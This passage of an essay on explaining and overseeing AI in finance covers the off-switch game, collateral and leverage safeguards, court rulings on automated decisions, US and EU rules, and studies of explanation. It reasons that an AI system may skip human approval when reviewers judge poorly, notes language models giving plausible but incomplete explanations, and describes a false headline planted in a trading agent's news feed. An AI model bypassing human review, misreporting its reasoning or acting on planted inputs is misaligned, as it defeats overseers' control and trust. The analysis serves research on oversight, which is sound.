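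Brunnermeier also suggests that central banks could bypass markets, for example by directing credit themselves. Saphir reports that Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh and many other central bankers prefer to avoid such intervention.

### The off-switch game

The remaining proposal is to design AI systems that treat their stated objective as incomplete. Such a system would use its instructions as evidence about what people want, so it would have a reason to let people correct it. Brunnermeier bases this proposal on the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in 2017.

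In this game, a system can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. Let U be the action's value to the person, which the system does not know. If the person knows U and blocks every harmful action, letting the person decide has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than the expected value of acting, E[U], or of switching off, which is zero.

Suppose a trade has a 60 percent chance of being worth $10 million to a bank and a 40 percent chance of costing it $10 million. Making the trade at once is worth $2 million on average. Deferring to a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × $10 million = $6 million, so the system should defer.

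The result changes if the person makes mistakes. If the person judges correctly with probability c, the value of deferring, in millions of dollars, is

0.6 × 10c − 0.4 × 10(1 − c) = 10c − 4.

This exceeds 2 only if c is greater than 0.6. If a person cannot understand the trade and approves half of all proposals at random, c is 0.5 and deferring is worth $1 million, so a system acting in the bank's interest will proceed without asking. The game therefore supports the proposal when people can judge the system's actions, but supports it less in the cases that worry Brunnermeier most.

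The system must also have acquired the intended uncertainty in training, which developers would struggle to verify. It would then have to infer from regulators' behavior what they want, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that people's behavior in general is consistent with many different preferences.

### Which safeguards need an interpretable counterparty

Rajan doubts that finance needs so many new policies before there has been more experience and debate, and points out that the industry already uses capital, collateral and margins to deal with parties it cannot explain. It uses supervision and "skin in the game", a personal stake in the outcome, to deal with conflicting interests. It uses competition, a diversity of participants, and limits on scale and leverage to deal with parties that are more capable. These safeguards differ in how much anyone has to understand about the counterparty.

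| Safeguard | What someone has to know | Need to interpret the counterparty |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral | What the pledged asset would sell for | None |
| Margins | How far prices might move before the position closes | None |
| Limits on scale and leverage | The size of positions and debts | None |
| Capital | How large losses could be | Some, if the requirement depends on the firm's own risk model |
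| Competition and diversity | Whether systems would make the same mistakes | Some |
| Skin in the game | Whether the person who bears the loss can control the system | Some, by that person |
| Supervision | Whether the firm follows the rules, and what its systems would do next | Little for the rules, much for future behavior |

Rajan's reply holds for collateral, but only up to a point. A bank that lends $80 against a bond worth $100 can recover its money as long as the bond loses no more than a fifth of its value, whether the borrower is a pension fund or an AI system that nobody can explain. But if many AI traders hold the same bond and sell it together, its price might fall by 30 percent, leaving the bank $10 short. The bank therefore still needs to understand the market, even if it doesn't need to understand the borrower. Brunnermeier expects AI to make markets harder to understand too,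 and the same problem would affect margins.

Rajan also suggests that correlated behavior may be the greatest danger, citing portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices fall, which many investors followed in the crash of 1987. To show that AI systems differ, Rajan asked three of them to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly and got three different verses. But systems that write differently may still respond to a price fall in the same way. A supervisor could test for this without interpreting the systems, by giving many firms' systems the same simulated crash and measuring how much each would sell. The test would cover only the crashes the supervisor thought of, and it would be reliable only for systems that behave in a simulated crash as they would in a real one.

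Leverage limits are less vulnerable to these problems because they restrict the damage from any strategy. They are also the kind of blunt rule Brunnermeier recommends, so the two economists disagree less about this remedy than about how much is new. Capital requirements based on a bank's own risk models are more vulnerable because a trading system can find risky positions that look safe in the model. Brunnermeier nevertheless offers this kind of regulation as a template for having supervisors vet the AI models that banks use. Supervisors would then have to judge how a system is likely to behave in untested conditions, and collateral and leverage limits are no substitute for that judgment.

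## What courts and regulators accept as an explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, that rated the customer as not creditworthy enough. The customer, called CK in the court papers, asked for an explanation, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court's judgment, sets out what explanation a company owes someone in CK's position.

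### A very good score and a refusal

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The company went to court, arguing that because of trade secrecy it did not have to tell CK more than it already had. It had sent her a score and a statement that it had weighted certain social and demographic facts about her equally.

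In 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough for CK to understand how the company had arrived at her score. The city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but declined to do so because it considered that Dun & Bradstreet had met its obligation, although the company had provided nothing new since the ruling.

CK then took the city to a Vienna court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought the company should provide the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the company should also provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

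The Vienna court also saw clear signs that the company's account was false. The information sent to CK showed very good credit, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The court asked the Court of Justice what kind of explanation the law required and whether CK had a right to check it.

### Why a formula was not enough

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Its main reason was that the GDPR lets people contest significant decisions made solely by automated means, and they cannot do this properly without understanding why the decision was made.

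The explanation must therefore be concise and intelligible to the person who receives it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation qualifies, and a company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The lender with the neural network would not satisfy the law by handing over the weights, even though anyone who had them could reproduce the applicant's score exactly.

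The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one she had received, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain the difference.

Trade secrecy does not remove these duties. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the expert's list of scores. A judge with an expert's help may therefore be able to examine a formula that would mean little to CK. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

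### Could a learned rule meet the standard?

The judgment does not describe how Dun & Bradstreet built its system. The expert's request for factors and ranges suggests a scorecard that awards points for each fact about a person, which is much easier to explain than a neural network. But the court's reasoning applies to both, because a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining its decisions.

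The court's suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, which the lender could easily provide. For example, it could say that debt payments of 33 percent of income would have been low enough for approval. The lender could find this figure by rerunning the declined application with lower debt payments, without understanding the network's weights, and a court's expert could repeat the calculation.

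The answer would be accurate only if everything else stayed the same. Inputs interact in such a network, so 33 percent might no longer be enough if the applicant changed jobs or local unemployment rose. A smaller loan might also have reversed the refusal, so the lender would have to choose which change to mention. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that this choice gives whoever makes it power over the person who needs the decision reversed. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents what to change to get their child back. They might have to move house or start medical treatment without being able to see why it would help.

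The "principles actually applied" are harder to explain. Charts like those of Sirignano and colleagues would describe them only in part. A national court might still accept such charts, because the Court of Justice asked for a description that lets people understand which of their data the system used. That requires much less than a complete account of the decision rule. A company could probably meet this standard for a learned rule, and its explanation might omit much of what the network had learned.

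### The Houston teachers' scores

A plain-language explanation would not have solved the problem facing teachers in Houston, Texas. From 2011 to 2016, the school district based a significant part of their evaluations on "value-added" scores, which estimate how much a teacher contributes to students' test results. The district could dismiss teachers over these evaluations and, according to Courthouse News, announced a goal of dismissing 85 percent of those it rated ineffective.

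The software company SAS Institute calculated the scores with a system called EVAAS. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, and as Education Week (2017) explains, neither the teachers nor the district could see how SAS calculated the scores or check their accuracy. The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, arguing that teachers facing dismissal had a right to enough detail to show that the decision was a mistake.

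In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, Judge Smith (2017) noted that no court in that circuit had considered the use of private algorithms to dismiss teachers. Smith refused to throw out the claim that the algorithms' secrecy violated the teachers' constitutional right to a fair procedure, and the two sides settled later that year. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said this effectively ended such dismissals in Houston because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standards.

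CK needed an explanation she could understand, while a Houston teacher needed enough information to recalculate a score. If a clerk had entered the wrong test results, the teacher could have found the mistake with the formula and the data, but not with a clear summary of the method. SAS could have supplied the formula and the data, and nobody needed new concepts to explain a method that people had designed, so this was ordinary asymmetric information.

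### Adequate reasons and faithful ones

Records like these show which reasons a court considers adequate for a particular purpose, such as contesting a decision. They provide little evidence about whether those reasons accurately describe how the system reached its result. The Vienna court became suspicious because a very good score did not fit a refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had instead blamed CK's address, its account would have fitted the refusal, and the court might have accepted it whether or not her address had affected the score.

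Language models in the hint experiments often gave plausible but incomplete explanations. A judge reading one would have no obvious reason to doubt it and would need an expert to test it by rerunning the system with different data.

Courts also hear only the cases people bring, and few people would spend years in court over a €10 phone contract. Many disputes end without a finding about the system. The Houston settlement, for instance, did not establish how many of the teachers' scores were wrong. Even a long list of accepted explanations would therefore not show how often companies' explanations were true.

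### The duties to explain in 2026

American lenders must give applicants specific reasons for refusing them credit, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which also covers how lenders communicate refusals, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended the regulation in April 2026, effective July 21. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes: the rule removes the "effects test", narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programs. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) describes the same three subjects. Neither document lists a change to the duty to give reasons, so that duty remains in force.

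The loss of the effects test still matters for opaque systems. The test covered policies that harmed a protected group, even unintentionally, and because it relied on results, applicants could use it without knowing how a lender's system worked. Without it, they depend more on the reasons lenders choose to give. Outsiders will also have less data for comparing those reasons. According to KPMG, a separate rule on small-business lending no longer requires lenders to report why they denied applications or what prices they charged.

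The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a separate right to explanation. People can ask an organization to explain the main elements of a decision that significantly harmed them and the part a high-risk AI system played in it. Most systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The right also covers decisions that a person makes with an AI system's help, whereas CK's case concerned decisions made solely by automated means. The Act as adopted scheduled this right, along with most of its duties for high-risk systems, to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those duties. The GDPR right does not depend on that timetable.

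Bank supervisors care more about whether a model works than about what a bank tells an applicant. For more than a decade, the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 set the American standard for managing the risks of models. It called for banks to have staff independent of the developers examine a model's design, monitor its use and compare its predictions with results. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SR 26-2 and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's Bulletin 2026-13 replaced it in April 2026. Both exclude generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The new guidance still appears to cover the mortgage network, which is neither generative nor agentic, but it excludes a trading agent built on a language model.

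Ren and colleagues argue that older oversight relied on three assumptions: a system's logic was written down, its state was recorded in the firm's books, and the same inputs would produce the same decision. Trading agents built on language models break all three. Ren and colleagues would therefore base reviews on records that the agent cannot change, and treat the agent's own explanation as a claim to test.

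In their invented example, someone slips a false headline about an Nvidia upgrade into an agent's news feed. The agent buys 2,000 shares on the third day and 1,000 on the fifth, stating 90 percent confidence. A reviewer finds that the original news source never carried the headline, that the agent's past calls at 90 percent confidence were right only 60 percent of the time, and that the broker holds 2,800 shares for the firm instead of 3,000. The reviewer can also rerun the fifth day's decision without the headline to test whether it caused the purchase. These checks require thorough records but no translation of the agent's decision rule. None of the studies Ren and colleagues reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

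### Opacity as a choice

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) focus on the institution that uses a system rather than the system itself, and treat that institution as an agent whose principal is the public. Even private lenders are agents in this sense, because laws against discrimination give them duties to the public. A lender chooses its model and how much to disclose. It has a reason to disclose too little, because disclosure exposes it to lawsuits, bad publicity and competition, while much of the benefit goes to others.

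Institutions usually justify secrecy by arguing that applicants would game the system, that competitors would copy it, or that nobody could understand it anyway. Cofone and Strandburg find each justification weaker than it sounds. Gaming is a serious risk only if the system relies on an imperfect proxy and applicants can easily change what it measures without becoming better qualified. A charity that wants committed staff could safely announce that it favors people who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, since few uncommitted people would do that to get a job. If it favored anyone who had volunteered for ten hours in total, uncommitted applicants could easily qualify.

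The trade secrecy argument is meant to protect investment in new products, so it is weak when a public body has already paid for a system's development, as some do. An institution that cites complexity chose the model itself, and a simpler one often performs nearly as well, though the simple rules in Blattner and colleagues' first test were clearly less accurate than the complex model. A company can still disclose a complex model's training data, training target and error rates.

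This account fits the Houston case well, because SAS withheld a method it could have shared. It answers Brunnermeier less well, since a lender could disclose everything it has and still not understand its own network. Cofone and Strandburg would still make the lender justify its choice to use the network.

### A test based on errors

Cofone and Strandburg propose using the pattern of an institution's mistakes to decide when it owes the public more information. The mistakes are false negatives, people who deserved a favorable decision but did not get one, and false positives, people who got one without deserving it.

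| Applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 760 | 720 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 40 | 80 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 60 | 20 |
| Would default, refused | 140 | 180 |

The lender makes 100 mistakes in each group, so it can truthfully report that it is 90 percent accurate for both. But it refuses 5 percent of the creditworthy applicants in group A and 10 percent of those in group B, and it approves 30 percent of the bad risks in group A and only 10 percent of those in group B. Its mistakes mostly benefit group A and harm group B.

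Cofone and Strandburg would require institutions to publish such figures for important decisions, because the figures reveal almost nothing useful to a competitor or a dishonest applicant. Low error rates for every group would raise little suspicion. High rates of both kinds of error, or a pattern like the one in the table, would require a justification. If the lender could not provide a good one, it would have to disclose more, perhaps starting with its data sources and training target and later showing its code to an auditor or a court. An institution that had never measured its errors would fail the test.

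The test does not require anyone to put the decision rule into human terms, because it uses only a table of decisions, outcomes and group membership. A neural network, a written rule or a group of loan officers could have produced the same numbers. The test checks whether the lender has served the public properly, and the results may stem from human choices that people can describe, such as which data to collect or which mistakes to tolerate.

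A real lender could not fill in the whole table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It would know that it approved 82 percent of group A and 74 percent of group B, and that 7.3 percent of its group A borrowers and 2.7 percent of its group B borrowers defaulted. These figures suggest that it held group B to a stricter standard, but the gap in default rates could also arise if group B contained more very safe borrowers. Cofone and Strandburg accept estimates, for instance from a closer review of a sample of cases, and would treat large differences in approval rates as enough reason to ask further questions. The lender could also approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay.

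An unequal pattern of errors can have an innocent cause. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found that a risk score that ignored race and gender was inaccurate for some groups. A score that used both would have been accurate for every racial and ethnic group, but it would have lowered the approval rate for Black borrowers by more than three percentage points and raised the rate for women by about one and a half. The lender's errors came partly from a precaution against discrimination, so many people might not want the lender to correct them. This supports Cofone and Strandburg's decision to treat such patterns as a reason to demand an explanation, not as proof of misconduct.

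The test can also detect only patterns that someone thinks to look for, because the table compares two groups that people already have names for. If the network treated "stretched" applicants unfairly and nobody had noticed what those applicants had in common, no table would show it.

### Whether good results can replace reasons

If error rates can be measured without understanding a system, regulators might focus on them and worry less about explanations. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, argue for a shift in this direction. They point out that explanations of complex models are often unreliable and can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. A medical tool that gives dependable diagnoses is useful even if its workings are hard to understand.

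Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel would require testing before and after a system goes into use, with independent bodies testing high-risk systems, and would impose liability for failures. Developers would still have to provide explanations where the cost was reasonable, so that good test results do not become an excuse for secrecy. They leave open how well anyone can validate a system that keeps changing, the kind that worries Brunnermeier most.

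The opposing view starts from the individual applicant. The lender in the table is 90 percent accurate, but an applicant it has refused cannot tell from that figure whether the refusal was a mistake. Only reasons specific to the case might reveal, for example, that the lender had confused the applicant with someone else. The Court of Justice based its ruling on similar reasoning.

Some philosophers, cited by Pamuk, argue that people have a right to an explanation, and that a government's AI systems are democratically legitimate only if the government explains them. On these views, the government would owe an explanation even if its system had a perfect record. Pamuk gives the example of a US State Department policy announced in March 2025, under which an AI tool searches foreign students' social media posts for signs of support for terrorist groups. The department reportedly revoked 1,400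 visas in the first month and a half. It did not show students the evidence or explain how it used the tool. Even if the tool classified every post as intended, people could still ask whether a student should lose a visa over such posts.

Pamuk therefore wants governments to justify the system as a whole, in terms the public can understand and by standards set through politics. They would explain how the system distributes benefits and burdens and who is responsible for it. Most of this concerns human decisions, so governments could explain it even if nobody can put the system's decision rule into human terms. But it would not have told CK why she was refused a phone contract.

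A lender can usually test its system and give reasons for its decisions. The two demands conflict only if the best-performing system is one that nobody can explain well. If a regulator then insists on reasons, some applicants will get worse decisions but be able to challenge them. This seems more acceptable for a loan than for a medical diagnosis, where a patient would probably prefer the more accurate tool.

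### Loan officers who preferred not to know

A good explanation is useless if the person who could act on it avoids reading it. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested this with online participants who acted as loan officers for a private American lender. They decided how the lender should allocate two real $10,000 loans and could approve both or only one, according to the registered design, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025).

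*Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, reports that some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 only if the borrower repaid. Before deciding, they could choose whether to see an AI system's prediction and an explanation of it. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

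Participants were apparently avoiding evidence of bias, because the effect faded when the explanation was purely financial or when the demographic information was hidden. Explanations that revealed a penalty for race or gender made participants 7.4 percentage points more likely to move toward treating the borrowers equally, so someone who wanted the bonus had a reason not to look. When other participants could penalize people who had accepted a biased recommendation for profit, they imposed penalties 51 percent higher on those who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

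The participants were not professional lenders, and they had at most a dollar at stake. A bank's staff would also have to consider the law and their careers, which could make them more careful or more anxious to avoid written evidence of bias. The experiment supports Cofone and Strandburg's view that people sometimes choose opacity, but it does not show how often institutions do. It also did not test rules that cannot be put into human terms, since its explanations used the familiar concepts of race and gender.

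Guilt was only one reason people undervalued explanations. In a second experiment, participants predicted whether borrowers would repay and stated how much they would pay for an explanation. After they received private information that made the explanation more useful, they offered 25.6 percent less for it. Participants who first took a short tutorial offered 23.7 percent more. A bank that wants its loan officers to use explanations may therefore have to teach them how to combine these with what they already know about a borrower.
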